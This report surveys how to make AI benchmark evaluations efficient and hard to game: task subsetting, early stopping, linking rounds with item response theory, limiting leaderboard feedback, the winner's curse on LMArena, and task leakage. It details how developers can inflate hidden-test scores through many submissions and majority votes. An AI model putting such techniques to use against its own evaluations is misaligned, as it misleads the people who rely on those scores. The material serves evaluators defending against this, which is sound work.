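Determining only which system scored higher took about 88 tasks (15% of 585) on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps through code. It took about 70 tasks (25% of 278) on Tau-bench, though that result comes from only four systems, and about 450 (90%) on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 software repair tasks, even 95% of the tasks were not enough to meet the targets.

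SWE-bench Lite failed because the rule left too many comparisons unresolved, not because it picked the wrong winners. A quarter of the tasks were enough to meet the error and coverage targets, but 56% of comparisons were unresolved at that point, and 27% were still unresolved with 95% of the tasks. Many of the systems had similar scores, with 44% of pairs finishing within 10 points of each other, compared with about 30% in AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified. When Huang asked only whether one system was more than 5 points ahead, SWE-bench Lite needed 55% of its tasks, and for 10 points it needed 35%.

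SWE-bench Verified needed 90% of its tasks even to test whether one system led by more than 10 points. Close scores don't explain this, since the gaps were about as wide as AppWorld's. The coverage rule is a more likely cause, because it requires a partial run to include nearly the right number of tasks from every repository, including the small ones. On SWE-bench Lite, allowing each repository to fall one task short lowered the requirement to 75%. Part of the difference between 15% and 90% therefore comes from how strictly Huang defined a representative sample.

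A test on tau-bench shows why such a rule is useful. Running only the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 11.5% as much as running all of them, but never properly covered the benchmark's three areas. The partial run missed four of the five cases where one system was really more than 5 points ahead.

Huang's fractions describe how well a partial run predicts the result on a fixed pool, not on new tasks.

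### Keeping the tasks that separate systems

Tasks that every system passes or every system fails add nothing to a ranking. In a simple statistical model of pass/fail tasks, the information a task gives about a system's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of passing, and this is highest when p is 50%. Ndzomga therefore proposes keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed.

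Ndzomga tested the rule on seven HAL benchmarks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work in a command line. In each test, Ndzomga used some agents' results to choose tasks, then used those tasks to rank other agents, including agents with new scaffolds. The rule removed 44% to 70% of tasks. The rank correlation between the resulting rankings and those from the full benchmarks (1 means an identical order) averaged 0.94 without SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, and 0.91 with it.

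The filter's advantage over a random subset of the same size varied widely between benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, its correlation was 0.92, while random subsets averaged 0.81. On Terminal-Bench, both figures were 0.98. All these correlations are somewhat inflated, because the chosen tasks also count towards the full score. The filter was much better at preserving the ranking of agents than at predicting their scores, so it suits a leaderboard better than a test of whether an agent exceeds a fixed standard.

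Ndzomga left out two other HAL benchmarks, ScienceAgentBench and AssistantBench, because they lacked clear pass/fail results for each task. SciCode appears only in the detailed results because just four of its 65 tasks fell in the 30–70% band. Ndzomga advises against the method when fewer than 10% of tasks fall in the band, when the evaluator needs absolute scores, or when too few agents will be tested later to justify the cost of the first full runs.

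Other ways of choosing tasks also shorten some benchmarks much more than others. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard, and looked for subsets of tasks that gave the same pattern of successes as the full benchmark. Keeping rank correlations at 0.95 or above required 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld, but 52 of the 63 in its successor, OSWorld2. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and concluded that no reduction is safe everywhere. Random sampling can still perform comparably to more complex methods.

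Selecting informative tasks conflicts with keeping them secret. The evaluator needs five to ten agents' results on the full benchmark to estimate pass rates, so every task may reach several developers before the evaluator knows which ones to select. Ndzomga then recommends keeping the selected set fixed until its rankings diverge from the full benchmark's. On Terminal-Bench, every new agent would receive the same 39 tasks, so the first round would expose all of them.

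An evaluator could instead draw fresh tasks from the middle band each month, but at the reductions Ndzomga found, filtering a pool of 400 would leave only 120 to 224 usable tasks. At 33 a month, they would last about four to seven months rather than twelve.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

The evaluator can also set the number of tasks during testing, based on the results so far. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes optstop, a tool from UK AISI that updates a 97% credible interval for the score as results arrive. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, or when further results have almost stopped narrowing it. If the pass rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the measured width by five before checking whether to stop, because a single success can matter in a safety test.

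In nine trials, mostly with 200 questions and ten answers to each, stopping early would have cut the number of answers by 57% to 97%. The resulting scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.6 points. None of the trials used agent tasks, and Pilditch expects smaller reductions with fewer questions or repetitions. An evaluator who runs each agent task only once has no repetitions to cut. In separate simulations of pass/fail scores, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so the tool's intervals may be too narrow.

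The 95% guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval applies to a number of tasks fixed in advance. An evaluator who checks after every task and stops as soon as one system appears significantly ahead has many chances to be fooled by a lucky run. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

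Early stopping helps secrecy when systems' scores are far apart, because the evaluator sends out fewer tasks. If every system receives tasks in the same random order, any two systems will both have attempted every task in the shorter run, so the evaluator can still compare them task by task. Comparing systems with similar scores may take almost the full benchmark, as Ling and colleagues note. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead stops an agent partway through a task once its result is predictable. This saves computing time, but the developer has already received the task.

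### Putting different rounds on one scale

When the evaluator draws new tasks each month, a higher average in June may come from better systems or easier tasks. Item response theory, another method from educational testing, estimates the two separately. In its simplest form:

log-odds of passing = system's ability + task's easiness

A system with ability 0.5 has a 75% chance of passing a task with easiness 0.6 and a 50% chance with easiness −0.5. A common extension multiplies ability by each task's discrimination, a number that is larger for tasks that separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply. Two systems that pass the same percentage of tasks can then have different abilities if they passed different tasks. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses these abilities instead of accuracy, and picks each model's next question based on its earlier answers. This makes each test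 more efficient, but models take different tests.

The theory can't put two rounds on the same scale if they have nothing in common. Adding 1 to every ability and subtracting 1 from every easiness leaves all the predicted pass rates unchanged, so the zero point of each round's scale is arbitrary. The evaluator can align the scales using anchor tasks, which appear in both rounds. Suppose the evaluator sets the average ability to zero in each round, and the anchors come out 0.4 easier in June than in May. The tasks haven't changed, so June's systems must be 0.4 better on average. The evaluator then adds 0.4 to every June ability and subtracts 0.4 from every June easiness, which puts both rounds on May's scale.

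*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses anchors in this way to compare English and translated versions of a test. The anchors are the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. After the anchors fix the scale, a statistical test checks whether any other questions became unusually easy or hard in translation. The same check could show whether a few reused tasks had suddenly become easier between monthly rounds.

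Systems can also link rounds. In Hardy and colleagues' data, no two benchmarks share a task, but nine models have results on all nine benchmarks, which helps to connect them. An evaluator can likewise keep some reference systems unchanged and run them on each month's tasks. If their scores fall, the tasks are probably harder.

The table estimates how precisely each method compares a new system tested in June with a different one tested in May. The estimates assume 67 tasks per round, pass rates near 50% and systems whose results differ on one task in five.

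| Link between the two rounds | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6 points |
| One reference system tested in both rounds | 7.7 points |
| 20 anchor tasks among the 67, weighted for best precision | 7.2 points |
| Four reference systems tested in both rounds | 6.1 points |
| May's system tested again on June's tasks | 5.5 points |

Even the best of these is too imprecise to detect a gap of a few points. Item response theory can combine the results of all the systems, but it needs many systems. Ten systems give only ten passes or failures on each task, which leaves the easiness of a medium task uncertain by about 0.6 on the model's scale, or 16 percentage points in pass rate. The simple model also assumes that a task is equally easy for all systems of the same ability. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes an extension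 for cases where particular questions favour particular language models. Hardy and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are common among agents.

Anchor tasks can also leak. If developers have learned them by June, the tasks look easier than they are, and the calculation overestimates the ability of every June system. Comparing the anchors with one another won't reveal this if they have all leaked to a similar degree.

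An evaluator can compare rounds without reusing tasks by running the same reference systems in each round. If their weights are public, the evaluator can run them on its own machines without exposing the tasks. The reference systems have to pass some tasks and fail others, because the evaluator can't tell from a model that fails everything whether June's tasks were harder than May's. As the tasks get harder, the evaluator will need stronger reference systems, and should run the old and new ones together for at least one round so that scores from before and after the change can be compared.

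## What released scores reveal about a hidden test set

An evaluator that runs reference systems on its own machines keeps its tasks secret but still publishes scores. If it scores new systems on the same hidden tasks every round, developers can use the published scores to fit their systems to those tasks without seeing them. Here, a task is one question that a system gets right or wrong, and k is the number of tasks in the hidden set, which the evaluator reuses in full each round.

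### Working out the answers from the scores

Suppose the hidden set has 400 yes/no questions, and a developer enters 200 submissions, choosing every answer by coin flip. The scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so about half the submissions score above 50% by luck. The developer keeps only those, which average about 52%.

The developer then builds a final submission that answers each question the way most of the survivors did. On a typical question, about 52 of 100 survivors are right, give or take 5, so the majority answer is right on about 66% of the hidden questions. The final submission gets that score but would still score 50% on new questions. With 1,000 random submissions instead of 200, the same procedure scores above 80% on the hidden set.

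The trick works because every score contains a little information about the answer key. A random submission that scores 53% agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote over many such submissions adds up these small agreements. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse because the developer's next submission depends on earlier scores from the same test.

With q submissions and k hidden questions, the final submission gains roughly 0.225 × √(q/k), as long as the gain is small. A larger hidden set therefore reduces the gain. With 200 submissions, the final score is about 79% on 100 questions, 66% on 400 and 58% on 1,600.

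Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, tried this attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 hidden labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The final submission's public score was far too high, since its answers to the other 8,000 were no better than chance. Rounding the scores offers limited protection, because their proof that the attack works allows each released score to be off by as much as 1/√k for k questions, which is 5 percentage points for 400 questions.

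### Releasing less information per submission

This can happen without anyone intending an attack. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a common routine. The analyst had 10,000 records for training and another 10,000 set aside for testing, called the holdout. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by coin flip. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that the holdout confirmed, and combined the 500 strongest into a simple classifier. Its true accuracy could only be 50%, but it scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes.

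Their remedy, a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, compares the holdout score with an estimate the analyst already has, such as the score on the training data. If the two are close, it returns the estimate, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

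Thresholdout adds noise to both the comparison and the answer, so replacing any single holdout item would barely change what the analyst is likely to see. This property, called differential privacy, makes it hard to fit a system to particular items. The number of queries can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted queries grows no faster than the square of that size. With a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the worthless classifier's accuracy. It also let the analyst find a good classifier when Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real connection to the label. The experiment used looser settings than their proof requires, so it shows that the method can work in practice but not that the guarantee holds at those settings.

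An AI evaluator could use the same idea by publishing a practice set and keeping a second set hidden. A developer would report its practice score, and the evaluator would either confirm it or release a noisy correction.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler, because it needs no practice set. When a new submission beats the developer's best score by a set margin, the evaluator releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points, a developer at 60% can obtain at most eight higher scores, no matter how many systems it enters.

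The proof that this works counts the possible histories a developer could see, meaning which submissions set a new record and what score came back each time. Only a few submissions can set records, so there are relatively few possible histories and relatively few systems the developer could ever be led to submit. The evaluator can therefore treat those systems as if they had been fixed before the test, and choose k large enough that probably none of them gets a badly misleading score.

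In the random-guess attack, Blum and Hardt's Ladder kept the error close to what chance alone would produce. Blum and Hardt also designed a version that doesn't require choosing a margin. It releases a score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the task-by-task difference. To see how this version would affect honest competitors, they reran a real photo-quality prediction competition with 1,785 submissions. Only two of the top ten places changed in the final ranking and three in the public one, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

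The Ladder protects against a developer who makes many submissions, but not if the developer spreads them across several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. An evaluator of commercial AI systems can usually tell which developer is behind each submission, though a company could still enter models through a partner.

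### How many tasks for how many submissions

A hidden test set can score a great many systems accurately if the developer fixes all of them before seeing any scores. With q systems and k tasks, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2q·exp(−2ε²k). Keeping every score within 5 points with 95% probability then takes about 740 tasks for one system, 1,660 for 100 systems and 2,580 for 10,000. These figures are higher than those for ordinary confidence intervals because the bound holds for any pass rate. The number of tasks required grows with the logarithm of q, so each hundredfold increase in submissions adds about 920 tasks.

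Adaptation changes this growth. The table assumes that the evaluator wants to keep the error at a fixed level.

| Submissions and released scores | Growth of the tasks needed (k) | 100 times as many submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, every score released | log q | Adds a constant number of tasks |
| Adaptive, every exact score released | At least q | At least 100 times the tasks |
| Adaptive, every score released with carefully designed noise | √q | 10 times the tasks |
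| Adaptive, only the best score so far released by the Ladder | log q | Adds a constant number of tasks |

The second row follows from the majority-vote attack, whose gain depends on q/k. The third row is the best any method can do, up to a constant factor, if developers may ask for an accurate score for every system. That limit doesn't apply to the Ladder, because it gives most submissions no score of their own.

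The Ladder's advantage holds at a fixed accuracy, but greater accuracy requires many more tasks. Its guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of k, so halving the error takes about eight times as many tasks, compared with four times as many for systems fixed in advance. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced the factor of eight to a little under six by adding randomness to the method.

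### Reassuring results from older benchmarks

These are worst cases, and for years the evidence suggested that ordinary research fell far short of them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures closely, then tested old and new models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

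Recht and colleagues attributed this to slightly harder images in the new tests rather than to overfitting. The order of the models barely changed. If later models' progress had come from repeated use of the old test, their gains should have shrunk on the new one, but each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

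Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, shows competitors their scores on a public part of the hidden data throughout a contest, then uses a private part to decide the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Where the public scores of top submissions seemed slightly inflated, the difference was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

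The exceptions matter more for someone choosing k. One competition with a clear gap had a public set of 90 items. Another had about 4,000 items, but they came from seven people, so the effective number was much smaller. By contrast, the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions had public sets of roughly 3,200 to 530,000 items. Private AI benchmarks, such as the 100 ARC Prize tasks reused for about 10,000 scores, are often closer to the exceptions.

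Blum and Hardt had suggested that such good results occur because researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves, even when the leaderboard shows every score.

### Several scores per system

That explanation assumes there is one best score to beat. AI evaluators now commonly publish separate scores for coding, mathematics, safety and so on, and readers weight them as they like. Allouah and Duchi show that this can remove the protection.

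Suppose three systems are submitted in turn to a test of coding and science. The first scores 90% on coding and 10% on science, the second 60% on both, and the third 10% on coding and 90% on science. If the two subjects are weighted equally, the second system sets a record of 60% and the third averages 50%, so a single-score Ladder would not release the third system's score. But for a reader who cares only about science, the third system is the new leader. A leaderboard that serves every reader has to release that system's score, and each release gives the developer more information about the hidden tasks.

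Adding criteria exponentially increases the number of systems that can become the best in turn, each by a clear margin under some weighting. For a fixed number of criteria, the required k still grows with log q. But once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log q, k has to grow with √q, as it would if the evaluator had promised an accurate score for every submission. This is true even if the evaluator releases no scores and names only the approximate winner under each weighting.

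Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark they chose two real models with different strengths and built thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one of the two models according to a random rule. They entered the routers under two kinds of feedback. Single-score feedback revealed a router's average only when it set a new record. Multi-criteria feedback revealed a router's scores by category unless an earlier entry was at least as good in every category and better in one. Finally, they used a majority vote of the promising routers to choose which model should answer each question.

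The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. The score gap in the table is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions, and the figures are 90th percentiles over 250 trials. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused tasks | Score gap, multi-criteria | Score gap, single score | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score |
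|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 points | 7.22 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 points | 2.00 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 points | 3.48 points | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 8.36 points | 4.14 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router truly ranked first in any trial. The amount of feedback explains much of the difference between the two conditions. On HELM Lite, multi-criteria feedback revealed the scores of about 13,000 routers per trial. Single-score feedback revealed the scores of only two routers across all 250 trials, because random mixtures of the third- and fourth-ranked models almost never beat the leader's average.

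Single-score feedback did worst on LiveBench, which had by far the smallest reused set, even though the attacker made a sixteenth as many submissions there. This fits the theory, but the benchmarks differ in other ways, so size may not be the only reason.

Requiring a clearer improvement before releasing anything reduced false winners. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin cut them to 66.8% with multi-criteria feedback and 8.4% with a single score. Wider margins reduced them further but could also hide real progress.

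Allouah and Duchi's experiments show that the old reassurance may not carry over to leaderboards with many scores, but they don't show that today's rankings are wrong, because no ordinary developer enters 32,768 random routers. Automation could make ordinary development more like the attack. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tools that search through many prompts or program designs and use benchmark examples to choose among them, so a single developer can make many comparisons without deciding on each one.

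### Testing many variants and publishing one

A developer can also benefit from noise without learning anything about the hidden tasks, by entering several variants of a model and publishing only the highest score. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good. This is often called the winner's curse.

Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, became the best-known case. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. By May 2025, the site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models (LMArena, 2025). Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had privately tested many variants there and published only the ones they chose. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted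 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they used its models to measure the effect. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points, but a summary in the same paper gives an increase of about 100 points for only 10 variants.

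Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It said the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and had nothing to do with real Arena data. Arena estimates that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new users vote on the published model. It also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. It said any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that this policy had been public since March 2024.

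A developer who chooses the best result benefits from the noise within the intervals, so the fact that they overlap doesn't answer the complaint. Each interval extended about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. At that precision, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. The advantage shrinks with more votes per variant, so the operators' 11 points and a gain of 20 or more can both be right for different amounts of data. Larger gains require real differences between the variants, in which case part of the gain comes from choosing a better model.

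New votes are a good remedy for the winner's curse, but they don't show the public how many attempts a developer made. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, made this objection to an earlier reply from the operators, which he said skipped over the cherry-picking. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time per developer. The operators promised a milder change. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark the published score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

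A benchmark with fixed questions gets no fresh votes, but the evaluator can choose the winner on one half of the tasks and report its score on the other half. In simulations in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), this removed nearly all the bias, leaving 0.06 points on average. The winner's score still had a typical error of 1.64 points because each half had fewer tasks, compared with 1.97 points with no correction. A method that estimates the bias by resampling the questions did slightly better, with a typical error of 1.55 points.

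Some corrections need every candidate's score, which outsiders don't have when a developer hides its failures. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) develops a correction that adjusts the published claim without the hidden scores. An evaluator has an easier option, which is to publish how many variants it tested.

### More tasks, or fewer and coarser scores

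The gain from the majority-vote attack and the winner's curse both shrink in proportion to 1/√k, so quadrupling the number of tasks halves them. This gives an evaluator who reuses a hidden set a reason to make it as large as possible, provided that developers can't get hold of the tasks themselves.

Limiting submissions can achieve as much without new tasks. With a hidden set of 400 yes/no questions, 200 submissions could raise a worthless system's score by about 16 points. If the evaluator accepts one submission per developer each month, a developer's 12 submissions in a year could raise it by only about 4 points.

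The evaluator can also release less about each submission. A single average, updated only after a clear improvement, reveals much less than a full set of subject scores, but it is less useful to a buyer who needs a model for one subject. As a compromise, the evaluator can publish only the record score in each subject. Allouah and Duchi show that when readers compare systems on one criterion at a time, the number of possible new leaders grows in proportion to the number of criteria instead of exponentially.

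Retiring every task after one round reduces the risk from adaptive reuse, because last month's scores contain no information about the answers to this month's tasks. But small rounds are still subject to the winner's curse. Suppose a developer enters ten variants, each with a true pass rate of 60%, and their errors are unrelated. With 33 tasks, the highest score will be about 13 points above the true pass rate on average, compared with about 4 points with 400 tasks. Real variants tend to fail the same tasks, which reduces this gap, but an evaluator with 33 tasks a month still has good reason to accept only one variant from each developer.

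## How test tasks become known, and how evaluators limit it

Limits on submissions and scores protect a hidden test only while its tasks stay hidden. Developers can get hold of a task, meaning one question or one agent assignment, at several points between the pool and the published score.

### How a task gets out

Publication exposes tasks fastest. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people quickly copy a new benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. So a developer who removes the original from its training data may still train on a copy. A model can also learn test material by training on text that a contaminated model wrote.

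A private task leaves the evaluator's control when the evaluator first sends it through a developer's API. If the developer stores it with customers' prompts, it can end up in a training set without anyone intending to cheat. An agent task reveals more than a question does, because the agent sends the files it opens and the output of its tools to the model as it works. The answer key normally stays with the evaluator, but a developer that employs experts to write training data can have them work out the answers.

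Writers, reviewers and contractors also see private tasks. Truong and colleagues point to a conflict of interest at Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also supplies training data to AI companies. Even if no test questions end up in the training data, that data may resemble the test, which would favour Scale's customers. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) recommend barring anyone who writes a task from entering a model in the same round, and letting only a small committee see the finished set.

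Publishing detailed results can also reveal test tasks. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tests AI agents on electrical engineering problems and publishes only overall results for the hidden cases, because an agent's solution to a case, or the scoring program's comments on it, would reveal the answer.

### How much exposure raises scores

Many audits count how much of a benchmark appears in a model's training data. Al-Lawati and colleagues collect several, mostly from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks when it evaluated GPT-3. For Llama 2, Meta found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. These figures measure overlap, but a model trained on a question once among trillions of words may do no better on it.

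Measuring the effect on scores requires comparable tasks that the model hasn't seen. In an early attempt in 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems, to match the public GSM8K benchmark. Cruz and Aji report that some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems. The two 2026 measurements described earlier are similar, at about 17 points for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and 16 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and both are probably near the top of the range.

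Trashchenkov found no such drop. Three agents averaged 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1 on the public cases and 0.97 to 1.00 on newly generated ones. But the benchmark was new, so developers had had little chance to train on it, and the scores were so close to the maximum that a small effect would have been hard to see.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects, but the evidence is weak. Liang, Yu and colleagues compared scores on public benchmarks with scores on ArxivRoll, a test that a program generates from recent research papers. For each pair of tests in the same subject, the overestimation score is the gap between the two scores divided by their average, so a model with 75% on the public test and 25% on ArxivRoll gets 1. Several models scored above 1 on the full measure, which also includes unpaired tests.

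ArxivRoll's tasks are quite different from those in the public tests. In one type of question, the model has to put shuffled sentences from a paper back in order, choosing from four options. Phi-4-Reasoning was right about 2% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. It probably failed to finish its answers, since the researchers cut off every answer after 50 tokens (words or parts of words). A low score of this kind doesn't show whether the model had seen the public benchmark.

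### How fast a pool runs out

Suppose an evaluator has N tasks, draws k at random each round, and puts them back afterwards. The chance that a particular task escapes one draw is 1 − k/N, and the chance that it escapes t draws is that number multiplied by itself t times. The expected share of the pool that developers have seen is therefore:

share exposed after t rounds = 1 − (1 − k/N)^t

If the evaluator instead retires each task after one use, the pool lasts N/k rounds. The table gives both results for a pool of 400 tasks.

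| Tasks per round (k) | Pool exposed after ten rounds of random reuse | Tasks in round 11 that developers have seen | Rounds a single-use pool lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 2 of 10 | 40 |
| 33 | 58% | 19 of 33 | 12 |
| 40 | 65% | 26 of 40 | 10 |
| 67 | 84% | 56 of 67 | just under 6 |

Single use protects tasks better than random reuse for as long as the pool lasts, because every task is new to developers when it is used. With 40 tasks per round and random reuse, 10% of the tasks in the second round are already familiar, and the share grows every round. However, single use exposes the whole pool in ten rounds, while random reuse exposes only 65% of it.

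Exposure raises the score in proportion to that share. Suppose developers train on every task they see, and this raises their systems' pass rate on those tasks by 15 points, which is close to the 2026 measurements. In round 11, the average score is then about 3.4 points too high with 10 tasks per round and 9.8 with 40. But using more tasks reduces the standard error. For a system that passes 60% of unseen tasks, it is 15.5 points with 10 tasks and 7.7 with 40.

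The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. In round 11 it is about 16 points with 10 tasks, between 12 and 13 points with 20 to 40, and 14 points with 67. An evaluator who reuses tasks at random can therefore get a less accurate result by testing more of them, though the best number depends on how much exposure helps and how long the test has been running.

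The bias differs between developers. At 40 tasks per round, a company that has taken part in all ten earlier rounds has seen 65% of the pool, while a newcomer has seen none. If the two are equally good, the regular participant's system still scores almost 10 points higher. An evaluator who records which tasks each developer has received can at least tell which comparisons are biased in this way.

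### Exposure control in exams for people

Examiners had the same problem when they moved exams onto computers and offered them all year round. A computerised adaptive test chooses each question from the same pool, based on the candidate's earlier answers. Unless examiners restrict its choices, the program repeatedly picks the most informative questions, so a small part of the pool appears in a large share of exams.

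In 1985 J. B. Sympson and Rebecca Hetter, who worked on tests for American military recruits, proposed a remedy that became standard. The examiner sets a maximum exposure rate, such as 20% of candidates, and gives each question a probability of appearing when the program picks it. With that limit, a question picked for 60% of candidates appears only one in three times it is picked, and otherwise the program moves on to its next choice. The examiner finds these probabilities by running simulations, and must repeat them several times because holding back one question makes the program pick others more often.

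The method spreads exposure over the pool but doesn't reduce the total. If each candidate answers 30 questions from a pool of 400, the average exposure rate is 7.5% however the questions are chosen. Lowering that average requires a shorter test or a larger pool.

Exposure control also couldn't stop candidates from pooling what they remembered. In 2002, Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE exam for graduate school applicants, suspended the computerised version in China, Taiwan and South Korea and went back to paper. It had found websites where candidates posted questions and answers from memory.

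A maximum exposure rate would help less in AI evaluation, because sending a task to a developer even once fully exposes it to that developer. Giving different developers different tasks would limit what each one learns, but the evaluator would lose the precision that comes from comparing systems on the same tasks.

### Using each task once

Using each task only once is practical when new tasks are easy to make. Liang and colleagues compare their benchmark, ArxivRoll, to a one-time pad, a cipher that uses each key only once. Every six months, a program turns passages from new research papers into questions about sentence order, missing sentences or what comes next. After testing, the researchers mark the questions as expired and publish them so that others can check the results.

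The program can produce as many questions as an evaluator wants, but more questions make a score more precise only if the evaluator also pays to run them. The program's random choices add little noise. When Liang and colleagues generated the test 32 times from the same papers, the standard deviation of one model's score was below 1 point. The commercial models' results, however, had margins of about 7 points in each subject, which fits a test of only about 40 questions.

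The source papers are public before the test begins, so a model that has trained on a paper may have memorized the order of its sentences. Generating questions automatically also limits what they can measure. The rank correlation between ArxivRoll and Chatbot Arena was between 0.61 and 0.76, which suggests that the test measures something useful, but testing whether an agent can repair software requires other tasks.

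Trashchenkov's benchmark has 41 families of engineering problems, such as calculating the current in a short circuit or scheduling the batteries in a small grid. To create each hidden case, a generator takes a public problem, keeps its engineering content, and redraws its numbers from a private seed, a starting value that determines all the random choices. It accepts the new case only if a reference program can solve it, the scoring program finds the solution valid, and no small change to the solution scores higher. Anyone can read how the generator works, but they can't predict the cases without the seed.

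In a trial of eight cases from each of 41 families, all 328 cases were solvable, and 40 families produced eight different cases. In the other family, the task is to locate a fault in a network. It had only a few possible locations and produced four different cases. Once the operator discloses the seed, the next round needs a new one.

Changing the numbers in a task does little to stop developers from training on that type of problem, because the task families are public and a developer can run the same generator with its own seeds to produce as many practice cases as it wants. An evaluator who needs more independent evidence also has to write new families, not just generate more cases from existing ones.

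### Promises not to keep the tasks

Some tasks are hard to replace, so their owners protect them through agreements with developers. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise private information on a computer or phone screen. The researchers withhold 120 of the 241 recorded sessions, partly because some contain real personal information. A developer who wants a score on the withheld sessions must give the researchers API access to its model and agree not to train on the data, let staff inspect it or keep it beyond temporary operating logs. If the developer can't give an adequate guarantee, the researchers advise against running the test.

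Such terms make deliberate misuse a breach of contract, but the evaluator can't see what happens on the developer's servers. *Double Blind Evals*, a 2026 proposal for secure testing, warns that tasks could leak into training by accident even under a contract and a no-logging system. According to Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, ARC Prize held back its best tasks and tested OpenAI's o3 model only on "semi-private" ones, because OpenAI operated the API and would have received anything ARC Prize sent.

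Bucknall and colleagues add that evaluators can have reasons other than fair scores to keep tasks secret. A test of dangerous cybersecurity skills, for example, may contain information that would help an attacker.

### Bringing the model to the tasks

An evaluator avoids exposing its tasks to the developer if the developer hands over the system. NIST has long tested face recognition this way. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images that it often keeps secret even after the test. Truong and colleagues regard this as the gold standard for face recognition, partly because NIST has no commercial stake in the outcome.

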